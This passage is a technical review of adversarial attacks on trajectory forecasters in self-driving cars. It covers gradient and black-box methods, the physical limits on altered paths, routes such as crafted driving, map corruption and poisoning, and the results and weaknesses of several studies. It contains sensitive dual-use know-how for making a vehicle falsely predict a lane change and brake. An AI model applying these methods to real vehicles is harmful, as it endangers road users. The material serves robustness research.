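# Adversarial robustness of learned trajectory prediction for road agents

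## How driving systems forecast other road users, and how the forecast can be attacked

Braking or changing lanes takes time, so a self-driving vehicle has to act on where other road users will be in a few seconds. Many driving systems predict this with a forecaster, a learned model that takes the recent motion of nearby road users, often with a map, and outputs their likely future positions. Most forecasters are neural networks, and like other neural networks they can fail badly when someone makes small, deliberate changes to their inputs. Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to such changes. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) describes the changes as small, worst-case perturbations of the input. They are worst-case because an attacker picks the shift in position that does the most harm, whereas ordinary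 sensor error has no particular direction.

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) describe their attack as the first of this kind on forecasters for self-driving vehicles. In their main example, an attacking vehicle drives straight along a slightly altered path, and the forecaster in the self-driving vehicle (the ego vehicle) wrongly predicts a lane change. The ego vehicle brakes to give way. On a motorway, unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end collision.

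### From sensors to a plan

Forecasting comes midway through a driving system's processing. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) feed a perception stage, which detects the objects around the vehicle. A tracker links these detections over time to build a history for each road user, which is a list of its past positions at fixed intervals. The forecaster uses the histories to predict likely futures. The planner then rules out paths that could lead to a collision and chooses the ego vehicle's path and speed, and a controller steers and brakes to match.

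The chain runs again at short intervals, so a single bad forecast may be replaced a fraction of a second later. To make the ego vehicle do something dangerous, an attacker usually has to sustain the error over several forecasts in a row. Zhang and colleagues therefore also built a version of their attack that maximises the total error over consecutive forecasts.

*Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) surveys the inputs to forecasting models. The basic input is the road user's past positions, as x and y coordinates, and many models add speed, acceleration or heading. Most recent models also use the histories of neighbouring road users, because road users react to one another. For example, a driver will probably brake if another car cuts them off. The third input is a high-definition map with lane boundaries, crossings and stop signs, usually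 cropped to 50 to 100 metres around the vehicle. The map keeps forecasts to plausible routes, but it also makes them depend on the map being current and on the vehicle knowing exactly where it is.

The same history can lead to different futures. A car approaching a junction in a lane that allows both going straight and turning left may do either, and its motion so far may not show which. A forecaster therefore usually returns several paths, each with a probability. Formally, it estimates $P(Y \mid X, I)$, where $X$ is the histories, $I$ is the map and other context, and $Y$ is the future positions.

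According to Abdel Madjid and colleagues, Tesla forecasts other road users' movements directly from sequences of camera images, while Waymo keeps perception, forecasting and planning as modules that it can test one by one. They add that it is hard to establish which algorithms companies run on the road. Researchers have therefore had to test attacks mostly on open research models, and can only infer whether the results apply to commercial vehicles.

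### Measuring the error

Researchers score a forecaster by comparing its output with what the road user went on to do. Write $\hat p_t$ for the forecast position at step $t$, $p_t$ for the true position, and $T$ for the number of steps. The average and final displacement errors are

$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat p_t-p_t\rVert \qquad\qquad \text{FDE}=\lVert \hat p_T-p_T\rVert$$

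Both are distances in metres. ADE averages over the whole forecast and FDE looks only at its last point. When a model returns $K$ paths, the usual practice is to score only the one closest to the truth:

$$\text{minADE}_K=\min_{k=1,\dots,K}\text{ADE}^{(k)}$$

and likewise for minFDE. The miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the $K$ paths ends close enough to the true end point. The Argoverse datasets set the limit at 2 metres. Waymo's *Motion Prediction* page, which gives the rules for the company's public forecasting contest, sets separate limits along and across the direction of travel and halves both for road users slower than 1.4 m/s. The off-road rate is the share of forecasts that leave the drivable area at any point. For $N$ cases with $K$ paths each,

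$$\text{off-road rate}=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{path } k \text{ of case } i \text{ has a point off the road}\big]$$

It is the only one of these measures that needs no true future, just a map.

Scoring the best of several predicted paths is a reasonable way to check that a model has covered the possibilities, but it is a poor guide to danger. Suppose a car goes straight, and the forecaster gives a 90% chance that it will cut across the ego vehicle and a 10% chance that it will go straight. The minADE is close to zero because one of the paths is right, yet a planner acting on the probabilities would brake hard. An attack can therefore do damage while barely changing minADE. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring only the most probable path.

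ADE and FDE also ignore direction. Three metres of error along the lane means the forecaster misjudged a car's speed, while three metres sideways puts the car in another lane. Zhang and colleagues therefore added four measures, each of which gives the average deviation in one direction (left, right, forwards or backwards). They argue that an average sideways deviation of half a lane, about 1.85 metres in their data, is likely to change what the ego vehicle does. That threshold is a rule of thumb from their case studies, and measures that take the planner into account test the effect on the ego vehicle more directly.

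### The models and the data behind them

The simplest forecasters use no learning. A constant-velocity model assumes that a road user will continue in a straight line at its last observed velocity. Kalman filters do something similar but also track uncertainty. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, put the useful range of such physics-based methods at about one second, compared with five seconds or more for deep learning.

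Older learned models use recurrent networks, which read an agent's past positions one at a time and keep a running summary. Trajectron++, a frequent target in attack studies, combines such a network with a map and a model of vehicle motion. Early map-based forecasters drew the road and the tracks as an image seen from above, while later ones represent lanes and tracks as chains of points. In *nuScenes Revisited*, Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) credit the later format with good accuracy from smaller models. Transformers, which learn how much weight to give each neighbour and each stretch of lane, then became the standard. *QCNet* and *HPNet* are both transformers, and *Pivot-Centric Trajectory Prediction* (2026) builds on them.

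Two newer approaches borrow from image and text generation. Diffusion models such as *MotionDiffuser* start from random noise and refine it step by step into plausible paths. Next-token models such as *MotionLM* divide motion into a vocabulary of small moves and predict one move after another, much as a language model predicts words. Some groups now use large language models, which can explain a forecast in words, though Dai and colleagues list slow computation among the main drawbacks of these models.

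Robustness research has not kept pace with these changes. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested Trajectron++ and ADAPT. Trajectron++ was already one of Zhang and colleagues' three targets in 2022. These results do not directly show how a next-token forecaster behaves under attack.

The datasets also differ in ways that affect attacks. nuScenes, first released in 2018, holds 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, with human labels twice a second. Forecasting studies typically use two seconds of history to predict the next six. Argoverse 2 has about 250,000 scenarios from six US cities, with positions recorded ten times a second, five seconds of history and six seconds to forecast. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains more than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds, according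 to *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), and entrants in Waymo's contest use one second of history to forecast eight. ETH and UCY, two older collections that researchers usually combine, consist of pedestrian tracks from fixed overhead cameras. Studies using them usually forecast 4.8 seconds from 3.2 seconds of history.

The histories in the large driving datasets are cleaner than those a vehicle has on the road, because dataset makers process the recordings offline to remove detection and tracking errors (*Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise*, 2026). *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that Waymo's researchers wanted high-quality tracks so they could study behaviour instead of perception noise. This is sensible for comparing models, but an experiment on these data adds the attacker's changes to a nearly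 perfect history, whereas a real vehicle would receive them on top of its own tracking errors.

### A forecast that goes wrong without a neural network

The constant-velocity model computes velocity from the last two positions. If a car is travelling straight down its lane, with one position every 0.5 seconds, moving only the last position 0.2 metres to the left makes the model calculate a leftward speed of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 m/s. Over six seconds this adds 2.4 metres to the original 0.2, so the forecast ends 2.6 metres to the left of where it would have been. Half a lane is about 1.85 metres, so the forecast now has the car in the next lane, or at least straddling the line.

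A sideways shift of $d$ in the last position moves the forecast at time $t$ by $d\,(1 + t/\Delta t)$, where $\Delta t$ is the time between positions. With $\Delta t$ = 0.5 seconds, the end of a six-second forecast moves 13 times as far as the last position. A shift of 0.2 metres moves the forecast by an average of 1.5 metres over its twelve steps. Zhang and colleagues' stricter test uses this average, and an attacker would need a shift of about 0.25 metres to meet it.

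The sensitivity comes from extrapolation. Any method that estimates speed from closely spaced positions and projects it several seconds ahead will magnify small errors in those positions, with or without a neural network. A model that also extrapolates acceleration magnifies them more. If it takes acceleration from the last three positions, the same arithmetic turns the 0.2-metre shift into about 17 metres after six seconds. The effect also appears in ordinary data with no attacker. Gadzhiev and Morochko (2026), in *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency*, ran both simple models on 24,984 Argoverse 2 scenarios. The constant-acceleration model had an ADE of 10.24 metres with ten positions a second and 5.98 metres with one. Its error was lower with fewer observations most likely because small position errors distort an acceleration estimate less when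 the positions are further apart.

One remedy is to measure speed over a longer period. If the model used the last two seconds, the same 0.2-metre shift would move the six-second forecast by only 0.8 metres. But the model would also respond more slowly to a car that really has begun to change lane. Filtering defences face the same trade-off.

A learned forecaster may share this weakness. Gadzhiev and Morochko compared the constant-velocity model with a small recurrent network that used only the history. The network had a lower overall ADE, 3.11 metres against 4.40, but constant velocity was more accurate for pedestrians. During development, when the network's only inputs were positions, its validation error was 12.3 metres against 4.3 for constant velocity, because it had failed to learn to use the car's speed. The researchers fixed this by adding the change between successive positions as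 an input, among other adjustments. The attacker in the example above alters this input. A network can learn to discount a suspicious last step, but experiments are needed to show how far real forecasters do so.

The 2.6 metres is also smaller than the final errors on unaltered Argoverse 2 data, which were 11.62 metres for the constant-velocity model and 8.25 metres for the network. An attack that adds a couple of metres could be hard to notice in averages that large, so a study has to report the clean error (on unaltered inputs) alongside the attacked error, and preferably the direction in which the forecast moved.

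### Ways to reach the forecaster

An attacker can get at a forecast from several points along the chain, and the access required differs greatly.

| Route | What the attacker changes | Access it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a crafted path | The attacking vehicle's real motion, and so its history | A vehicle near the ego vehicle, precise control of it, and some knowledge of the forecaster |
| Placing objects | What the sensors detect, and so the positions in the history | The roadside or another vehicle's surface, and some knowledge of the perception system |
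| Corrupting the map | Lane lines, boundaries or other map elements | The map supplier, the update channel or the vehicle's stored copy |
| Poisoning training data | Examples from which the forecaster learns | The data or labels, before training |
| Altering data inside the system | The history or map on its way to the forecaster | The vehicle's software or internal network |

The crafted path has received the most attention because the attacker doesn't need to break into any system during the attack. The ego vehicle's own sensors measure the movement of a real car. In Zhang and colleagues' scenario, the attacker has the forecaster's parameters or can at least query it. The attacker forecasts how the surrounding traffic will move over the next few seconds, computes the altered path and then drives exactly along it, perhaps under software control. They found that errors in forecasting the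 other traffic matter little, since the attacking vehicle's own path determines most of the effect. However, a human driver may struggle to follow a path to within 20 centimetres.

Attacks that use objects reach the forecaster indirectly, through the detector. If the detector's estimate of a parked car's position shifts by a few decimetres from one moment to the next, the forecaster receives a history of a moving car. Map attacks corrupt the forecaster's other main input, and *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists them among the known attacks. Poisoning takes place months before the vehicle is on the road, and the attacker may plant a backdoor, a hidden response that only a particular input pattern triggers.

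An attacker who can rewrite data on the vehicle's internal network has the most freedom, because the altered positions need not correspond to anything a car could do. This is also the weakest reason to worry about forecasters in particular, since such an attacker may well have simpler ways to cause a crash. Messages between vehicles are an intermediate case. Where a car receives its neighbours' positions by radio, as Gadzhiev and Morochko describe, a sender could report false positions without access to the inside of the ego vehicle, provided the messages pass any authentication the system applies.

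### What the attacker knows, and how the search works

A white-box attacker has access to the model's structure and parameters, and therefore to its gradients, which show how the output changes with each small change in the input. A black-box attacker has access only to the outputs. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) divides black-box attacks into three kinds: those that use the model's numerical scores, those that use only its final decision, and those computed on a different model in the hope that they transfer to the target. Transfer is a serious possibility in trajectory prediction, as Schumann and colleagues note that attacks pass readily between forecasters trained on similar data.

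Forecasters output coordinates rather than a label such as "stop sign", so they do not fit the decision-only category neatly, but *DTP-Attack* (2026) adapts the approach to forecasting. For the other black-box case, Zhang and colleagues used particle swarm optimisation, in which ten candidate alterations move through the space of permitted changes for up to 100 rounds, each drawn towards the best results so far. This takes many more runs of the model than a gradient method, but requires no knowledge of how the model works internally.

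The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which came to forecasting from image recognition. It works as follows:

1. Start from the true history, with no change or a small random one.
2. Run the forecaster and compute the error, for example the ADE.
3. Compute the gradient of the error with respect to each position in the history. It shows which way to move each position to raise the error fastest.
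4. Move every position a small step that way.
5. If the result breaks a limit, pull it back until it satisfies all of them.
6. Repeat from step 2, commonly for a hundred rounds or so, and keep the most damaging history.

In symbols, with $\delta$ for the change to the history, $\alpha$ for the step size and $\Pi_C$ for the pull back into the permitted set $C$, each round computes

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_C\big(\delta+\alpha\,\nabla_{\delta}\,\text{ADE}\big)$$

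The meaning of an attack result depends largely on the choice of $C$, which limits how the attack may alter a history. An image attack only has to keep every pixel change small, but an altered history must also remain something a car could drive. A perturbation bound, the largest distance by which the attack may move any position, is therefore not enough on its own. Zhang and colleagues' search attack sets this bound at 1 metre and also requires speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration to stay within three standard deviations of the dataset's average. When a candidate breaks a limit, the attack shrinks the whole alteration until it complies.

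In the constant-velocity example, the gradient is simple enough to work out by hand. Moving the last position 1 metre sideways moves the six-second forecast 13 metres the same way. Moving the position before it by 1 metre moves the forecast 12 metres the opposite way. Earlier positions have no effect. With a bound of 0.2 metres, PGD on the final error would therefore push the last position 0.2 metres to the left and the one before it 0.2 metres to the right. The forecast would end up 5 metres off, compared with 2.6 metres when only the last position moves.

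The resulting path drifts right and then swerves left, with a sideways acceleration of 2.4 m/s², compared with 0.8 for the single shift. A car can manage that, though a passenger would notice. With positions every 0.1 seconds, even the single 0.2-metre shift would imply 20 m/s², which is twice the acceleration of gravity and beyond any ordinary car. Zhang and colleagues saw a milder form of this pattern when they attacked neural networks. The acceleration in the resulting paths kept changing, which is rare in normal driving.

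## Attacks computed on recorded driving data

Most of the evidence on attacks against forecasters comes from experiments in which researchers alter one vehicle's history in a recorded traffic scene, run the forecaster on the altered scene, and compare the forecast with what that vehicle did next in the recording. The experiments require no driving, so a small team can attack hundreds of scenes. Zhang and colleagues established this approach in 2022, and later papers still use their search attack as a baseline.

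### How the search attack works

The attacker first chooses what kind of error to cause. Zhang and colleagues used ADE, FDE and their four directional measures (left, right, front and rear), which share one formula,

$$D_r=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat p_t-p_t)\cdot r_t$$

where $r_t$ is a vector of length one pointing in the chosen direction, relative to the way the car was really heading at step $t$. A forecast that sits 2 metres too far left at every step scores 2 on the left objective and −2 on the right. To fake a lane change, an attacker maximises the left or right objective. To fake braking, the attacker maximises the rear one.

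The attack then runs PGD for up to 100 rounds. It can move each position by at most 1 metre, and it must keep speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) within three standard deviations. The 1-metre limit is the room on each side of a car about 1.7 metres wide in the middle of a lane about 3.7 metres wide. Zhang and colleagues also checked three recorded positions on either side of the altered stretch, so that the altered path would join the real one smoothly.

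When an alteration $\Delta$ to the history $H$ breaks a limit, the attack multiplies all of it by a single factor:

$$\max\ \theta \quad\text{such that } H+\theta\Delta \text{ meets every limit},\quad 0\le\theta\le 1$$

In the constant-velocity example, PGD moved the last position 0.2 metres left and the one before it 0.2 metres right, which put the six-second forecast 5 metres off. If the car then returns to its recorded path, its sideways jerk peaks at 9.6 m/s³. The limit Zhang and colleagues computed for nuScenes is 1.07 m/s³, so $\theta$ is about 0.11. Scaling by $\theta$ shrinks the shifts to roughly 2 centimetres and the forecast error to about 0.6 metres. Under the limit for Apolloscape, a dataset of city driving, the shifts keep a third of their original size and the error is 1.6 metres.

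The attack therefore has to find smooth alterations, and the limits on them depend on the dataset. The limit on acceleration along the road is 9.9 m/s² for Apolloscape, about as hard as a car can brake on dry tarmac, compared with 2.6 m/s² for nuScenes and 1.5 m/s² for NGSIM, a set of motorway recordings. Errors in the recorded positions also loosen these limits, because they widen the spread of the accelerations computed from those positions.

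The black-box version replaces the gradient with particle swarm optimisation. On Apolloscape it was about as effective as PGD, though it needed somewhat larger alterations. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small search space. An Apolloscape history has six positions, so the attacker chooses only twelve numbers, compared with hundreds of thousands for an image. Keeping a forecaster's parameters secret therefore gives little protection against someone who can run the model as often as they like.

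### Results on three forecasters

Zhang and colleagues attacked three models: FQA, a recurrent network that takes only positions; GRIP++, which adds headings and represents nearby vehicles as a graph; and Trajectron++. They tested each model on 100 random scenes from each of the three datasets. Only nuScenes had a usable map, so they ran Trajectron++ on that dataset with and without the map, making ten combinations of model and dataset in total.

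On average, the attack raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150%. In 62.2% of attacks, the forecast moved by an average of more than half a lane width. That share seems to include deviations along the lane, which leave the forecast car in its original lane, so the share of convincing fake lane changes is probably lower.

The averages also cover a wide spread. This table gives the ADE in metres before and after the attack, without the map:

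| Forecaster | Apolloscape | NGSIM | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | 2.37 → 5.64 | 5.44 → 7.05 | 5.28 → 7.83 |
| GRIP++ | 1.97 → 7.14 | 7.29 → 9.24 | 5.46 → 8.32 |
| Trajectron++ | 1.31 → 7.11 | 2.31 → 9.64 | 5.31 → 8.73 |

Percentage increases in error can make an inaccurate model look robust. On NGSIM, attacks raised GRIP++'s error by only 27%, but that error was already 7 metres without an attack. On Apolloscape, attacks raised Trajectron++'s error by more than 400%, yet it was still slightly lower than GRIP++'s error on NGSIM without an attack. Clean errors were also higher where vehicles were braking, turning or accelerating hard. In Apolloscape scenes with an average acceleration above 1 m/s², the clean ADE was 31% higher than in calmer scenes, and the attacked ADE was 20% higher.

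Zhang and colleagues repeated the attacks on Apolloscape after deleting half of the surrounding road users, and again after deleting all of them. The prediction error under attack did not depend on how many remained. In 75 Apolloscape scenes with GRIP++, they also gave the attacker forecasts of the other traffic instead of its recorded movements, and the attack kept 95% of its effect.

When positions could move at most 0.2 metres instead of 1 metre, the attack still raised the ADE on Apolloscape by 86% and the FDE by 80%, down from 239% and 206%. The share of deviations above half a lane fell from 53.6% to 27%.

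Sustained attacks were weaker too. On Apolloscape, a three-second attack must fool six consecutive forecasts with a single path, and a position that helps fool one forecast may make another harder to fool. The ADE rose by 142%, and 22% of deviations exceeded half a lane. The three-second figures are a better measure of danger than the single-forecast figures because a single bad forecast is soon replaced.

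### Attacks that carry over to another model

Zhang and colleagues measured transfer between models on Apolloscape by dividing the error on the new model by the error on the model used to compute the path, then averaging this ratio over the six measures. Paths computed on GRIP++ and Trajectron++ kept 61% and 65% of their effect on FQA. Paths computed on GRIP++ and FQA kept only about 16% of their effect on Trajectron++, perhaps because it uses features that the other models lack. About 90% of the transferred paths raised the error, but some of these increases were too small to matter to a planner.

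More recent forecasters give a stranger picture. Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, built a common test platform and tried four models on rounD, a set of recordings from German roundabouts. They used a control-based attack, which alters a car's acceleration and the curvature of its path and computes the positions from those. One of the four, FJMP, does part of its processing outside the neural network, so they could not compute gradients for it and tested it only on paths made for other models. The figures are minADE over six forecasts, in metres:

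| Forecaster | Clean | Attack on the model itself, 1 m bound | Attack computed on ADAPT, 0.25 m bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 1.74 | 2.32 | 1.82 |
| AutoBot | 1.65 | 14.49 | 14.48 |
| Wayformer | 1.36 | 10.23 | 10.21 |
| FJMP | 2.02 | – | 12.60 |

Schumann and colleagues conclude that an attacker may not need access to the exact model in the vehicle. Their results are odd for a transferred attack, though, because a quarter-metre alteration computed for ADAPT did as much damage to Wayformer as a 1-metre alteration computed for Wayformer itself. If the optimisation were causing the damage, the size of the bound and the choice of model should both matter.

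A more likely explanation is that all the altered scenes have something in common that these three models cannot handle. The attack rebuilds each history from a vehicle model, which smooths it, and the researchers suggest that this smoothing is why ADAPT did slightly better on some altered scenes than on the originals. Running the rebuilt histories with no attack would show whether this explanation is right, but the only baseline in the comparison is the original scenes. Without that test, the jump from about 1.5 metres to more than 10 shows that the models are fragile but is only weak evidence about transfer.

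### The most accurate forecaster is not always the most robust

On Apolloscape and NGSIM, Trajectron++ had the lowest clean error of Zhang and colleagues' three models, but under attack its error was higher than FQA's on both datasets. On NGSIM, the attack raised Trajectron++'s error from 2.31 to 9.64 metres and FQA's from 5.44 to 7.05. The researchers explain that FQA predicts mainly from the last two positions, so changes to the rest of the history have little effect. Trajectron++ computes speeds, accelerations and headings from all of the positions, so a change to any position can affect the forecast. FQA's advantage under attack comes partly from ignoring information, which is also why it forecasts curves badly.

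The strength of this pattern depends on whether models are compared by the percentage increase in error or by the resulting error in metres, which is what a planner has to deal with. In *SA-Attack*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2024) searched for a damaging path constrained only by the 1-metre bound, then rebuilt it as one that a simulated car could follow. Their attack raised ADE by 120% on average. They judged Trajectron++ more sensitive than GRIP++, and its error did rise by a larger percentage. On nuScenes without a map, however, its attacked ADE was 7.31 metres against 7.43 for GRIP++, so the more accurate model was still marginally better under attack.

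Models with similar clean errors can also differ in how vulnerable they are to attack. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that predict the ego vehicle's own path. All three had clean errors below 0.08 metres, but under PGD their final errors grew by different amounts, up to nearly 8 metres. This is only indirect evidence, because the models did not forecast other road users and the attack could change any input, including the flags that record whether a neighbouring vehicle is present.

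Maps were the only extra input that helped consistently. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on nuScenes, Trajectron++ had an ADE under attack of 6.81 metres with a map and 8.73 without one. Yin and colleagues measured 5.34 with a map and 7.31 without. An attacker who moves a car cannot move the lanes, so part of the input stays correct. The map version's error rose by a larger proportion under attack, since its clean error was about half as large, but its forecasts were more accurate with and without an attacker.

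### Choosing where the forecast goes

Raising the error as far as possible may not serve an attacker. The worst forecast might send the attacking vehicle off into an empty lane, where nobody needs to brake. Tan, Wang and Kantaros (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors*, let the attacker specify the path that the forecaster should predict. For a chosen path $Y$, the attack minimises

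$$J=\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,\lVert \hat p_t-Y_t\rVert$$

where the weights $w_t$ add up to one. They gave later steps more weight, because where the car seems to end up usually matters more than how it gets there. The limits are those of the search attack, but each position has its own factor $\theta$. A violation at one position therefore need not shrink the alteration everywhere else.

They tested GRIP++ and Trajectron++ on 100 scenes each from Apolloscape and nuScenes, without maps. The chosen paths lay 0.9 to 2.7 metres from the true ones on average, and the forecasts landed within 0.03 to 0.28 metres of the chosen paths by the weighted measure. Random noise of a few centimetres left the forecasts 1.0 to 2.3 metres from the chosen paths. When they added the same kind of noise to the finished attacks, the forecasts stayed within about 0.5 metres of the chosen paths, so small errors in following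 the attack path would not ruin the attack.

In one example, the chosen path required a much higher speed than the car's history implied, and the attack could not produce it without looser physical limits. Computing each path took 13 to 162 seconds, far longer than the two or three seconds of driving it was meant to alter. Using 10 rounds instead of 100 reduced the time to between 4 and 39 seconds but made the results less accurate. Tan and colleagues suggest that an attacker could prepare a library of paths in advance, but they did not test this, and a stored path would have to suit the road and the speed at the time.

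Their clean errors, between 0.01 and 0.45 metres, also look implausibly low. Zhang and colleagues measured 1.3 to 5.5 metres for the same two models on the same datasets without a map. The two studies must differ in their scenes, training or calculations, and a model that predicts its test scenes almost perfectly may respond differently to an attack than a less accurate one. The result shows that an attacker can steer a forecast, but accuracy to within a few centimetres may not hold elsewhere.

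### The latest position and speed

In *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars*, Gibson, Babazadeh and colleagues (2024) changed one input at a time in Trajectron++ and in AgentFormer, a transformer-based forecaster, to find which inputs matter most. Changes to the history raised ADE by far the most, by an average of 17,200% for Trajectron++ and about 12,600% for AgentFormer. Nearly all of this rise came from changes to the most recent position and velocity.

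Each change was half of the input's full range in the data, or 40 metres for position. Both models also use the latest state in a way that makes this result almost automatic. Trajectron++ predicts accelerations and turns, then computes a path from the latest position and velocity. AgentFormer predicts movement relative to the latest position, then adds that position back. Shifting the starting point by 40 metres therefore shifts the whole forecast by 40 metres, whatever the network has learned. When Gibson and colleagues kept the starting state of Trajectron++ fixed and changed only the network's input, the median rise from altering the history was 83.4%, about the same as from altering the map image.

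The finding is still useful for understanding small attacks, because an error of 0.4 m/s in the starting velocity carries through the whole forecast, much as it does in the constant-velocity model, even in a well-trained network. Tan and colleagues' noise test is consistent with this. They moved each position at random by up to 2% of the distance between neighbouring positions, which is 10 centimetres for a car doing 10 m/s in data recorded twice a second. The clean error of Trajectron++ on nuScenes rose from 0.45 to 3.71 metres.

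This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' claim that Trajectron++ is exposed at every position in the history, because the two experiments allow different changes to the input. Gibson and colleagues altered single inputs regardless of whether a car could move that way, as someone sending false radio messages might. Jerk limits prevent an attacker with a real car from making the last position jump, so the path has to bend earlier to arrive there with the wrong velocity. Gibson and colleagues also trained both models on a small subset of nuScenes, which may have left the models weaker than the full versions.

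### Attacks that generate natural-looking paths

Other groups have trained a neural network to produce the altered history directly. In *Adversarial Attack on Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Fan, Wang and Li (2024) trained one network to generate paths and another to tell them from real ones.

Bai, Tian and colleagues, in *EL-Attack*, a method presented at a 2025 workshop, used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs it. The attack runs as follows:

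1. The encoder turns the attacking vehicle's history and the nearby lanes into a code with three parts: spacing along the road, steering intention (straight, left or right) and everything else.
2. The attack adds noise to the code, scaled to the vehicle's speed and its distance from the ego vehicle, and tilts the steering intention towards the ego vehicle's lane.
3. The decoder turns the code back into a history.
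4. During training, one penalty keeps that history close to the original, and another rewards forecasts that enter the road just ahead of the ego vehicle.

In 250 tests on the Argoverse dataset, Bai and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded 89.2% of the time against the forecaster VectorNet and 87.6% against TNT. SA-Attack succeeded 85.2% and 72.4% of the time, and the search attack 49.6% and 11.6%. The search attack also broke physical limits in 62.4% of its tests on VectorNet. It was designed to respect those limits, so the failures probably reflect a stricter check or a poor fit between the method and data recorded ten times a second. The search attack is therefore a weak baseline here. The new attack's 4-point lead over SA-Attack on VectorNet is small for 250 tests.

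Bai and colleagues also attacked Traj-LLM, a 2024 forecaster built on a large language model. The success rate was 41.6%, and ADE rose from 1.88 to 3.11 metres. They attribute this result to the language model's ability to find deeper patterns in the traffic. The attack may instead have been less well matched to Traj-LLM, since they trained it against VectorNet and then applied it to the other models. An attack trained on Traj-LLM might do better.

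### Attacks that need only a yes or no

*DTP-Attack* (2026) uses even less information than particle swarm optimisation. The attacker sets a threshold, for example that the forecast must shift at least 2 metres sideways or 3 metres along the road, and learns from each query only whether a given history passes. The method works backwards from a bad history to a subtle one:

1. Draw random histories until one passes the test. It may be far from the original.
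2. Take a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original about the same. If the new history fails the test, shrink the step by 5% and try again.
3. Step towards the original. If the result fails, shrink that step by 10% and try again.
4. Repeat until the steps become negligible or the 1,000 queries run out.

The search follows the boundary between histories that pass and histories that fail, getting closer to the true history. Most of the gain comes early. In one example on Apolloscape, the distance from the original fell from 9.48 to 1.20 after 24 queries and to 0.29 after about 2,000, twice the budget in the main tests.

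The attacks succeeded in 76% to 81% of cases against GRIP++ and Trajectron++, with alterations below 0.45 metres on the paper's measure. Against Trajectron++ with a map they succeeded in 41%. When the attacker aimed for a large error instead of a particular manoeuvre, ADE rose to between 1.9 and 4.2 times its clean value. These multiples are less informative than they appear because the search stops close to whatever threshold the attacker sets. For example, the forecasts moved about 2 metres sideways because the researchers set a 2-metre target. The size of the alteration needed to reach the target is a better measure of a model's weakness.

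*DTP-Attack* beat particle swarm optimisation in every comparison, but the comparisons favoured it because the researchers ran it first and then limited the other methods to alterations no larger than the ones it had found. The method uses only a yes-or-no answer about each forecast, but getting that answer requires comparing the forecast with the true future. A driver in the next lane can see whether the ego vehicle brakes but not what it forecasts, and nobody can replay one traffic situation a thousand times on the road. In practice the attacker would need a copy of the forecaster on a computer, which would also make the scores available.

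### Mostly old targets

Most of these results concern older models. GRIP++ dates from 2019, and Trajectron++, FQA, VectorNet and TNT from 2020. *DTP-Attack* appeared in March 2026 but tested only GRIP++ and Trajectron++. Only two studies in this section attacked forecasters published since 2023. *STEP* tested ADAPT and FJMP, where the unexplained jump occurred, and EL-Attack tested Traj-LLM. No study in this section attacked a diffusion model or a next-token model.

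The few newer results are mixed. ADAPT lost about 34% when attacked directly with a 1-metre bound, far less than Trajectron++ lost in the 2022 tests. FJMP, from the same year as ADAPT, failed badly on altered scenes. Newer forecasters may be more robust on the whole, but three models tested with three different set-ups are too little evidence to conclude that.

### What a recording cannot supply

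Zhang and colleagues, Tan and colleagues, Yin and colleagues and *DTP-Attack* all used only 100 scenes per dataset. If each scene counts once, a measured success rate of 41% could easily reflect a true rate of 31% or 51%, and the gap between 76% and 81% is too small to distinguish from chance. In many randomly chosen scenes, a wrong forecast would do no harm because the attacking vehicle is far away or moving away. None of the averages measures how often an attacker would find a useful opportunity.

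The reported errors are also selected in another way, because each is the worst that a search of 50 to 100 rounds or more could find for that scene. Such a search is the right way to look for weaknesses, but its result does not estimate how well the forecaster predicts an unusual driver who means no harm.

The other road users in a recording do not react to the attacking vehicle. If it drifted towards a neighbour on a real road, that driver might slow down or move over, and the forecaster would receive a different scene. Zhang and colleagues' test with predicted neighbours shows that an attacker can succeed without knowing the others' movements in advance, but those neighbours did not respond to the altered path either. The ego vehicle also does not brake when the forecast changes, so the attacker never has to deal with a target that slows down and drops back.

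When an attack alters only the history, experiments still score the forecast against the path the car took after its original history, which can also make a correct forecast look wrong. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that is about to turn left while its driver wants the ego vehicle to expect otherwise. The altered approach may leave the car in a position or at a speed from which it can no longer make the turn. If the forecaster then predicts that the car will not turn, the experiment records a large error because the car turned in the recording, even though on a real road it would have gone straight on.

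## Whether the altered trajectories could be driven

The car that can no longer make its left turn is one example of a wider problem. An attack computed on a recording produces a list of altered positions, and the attacker still has to drive a real car through them. Limiting how far each position may move does little to ensure that this is possible, because a car can change speed and direction only so fast. The same shift in position can require a gentle correction or one too abrupt for any car to make.

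### Ten centimetres at two sampling rates

An acceleration estimate needs three neighbouring positions:

$$a_t=\frac{p_{t+1}-2p_t+p_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}$$

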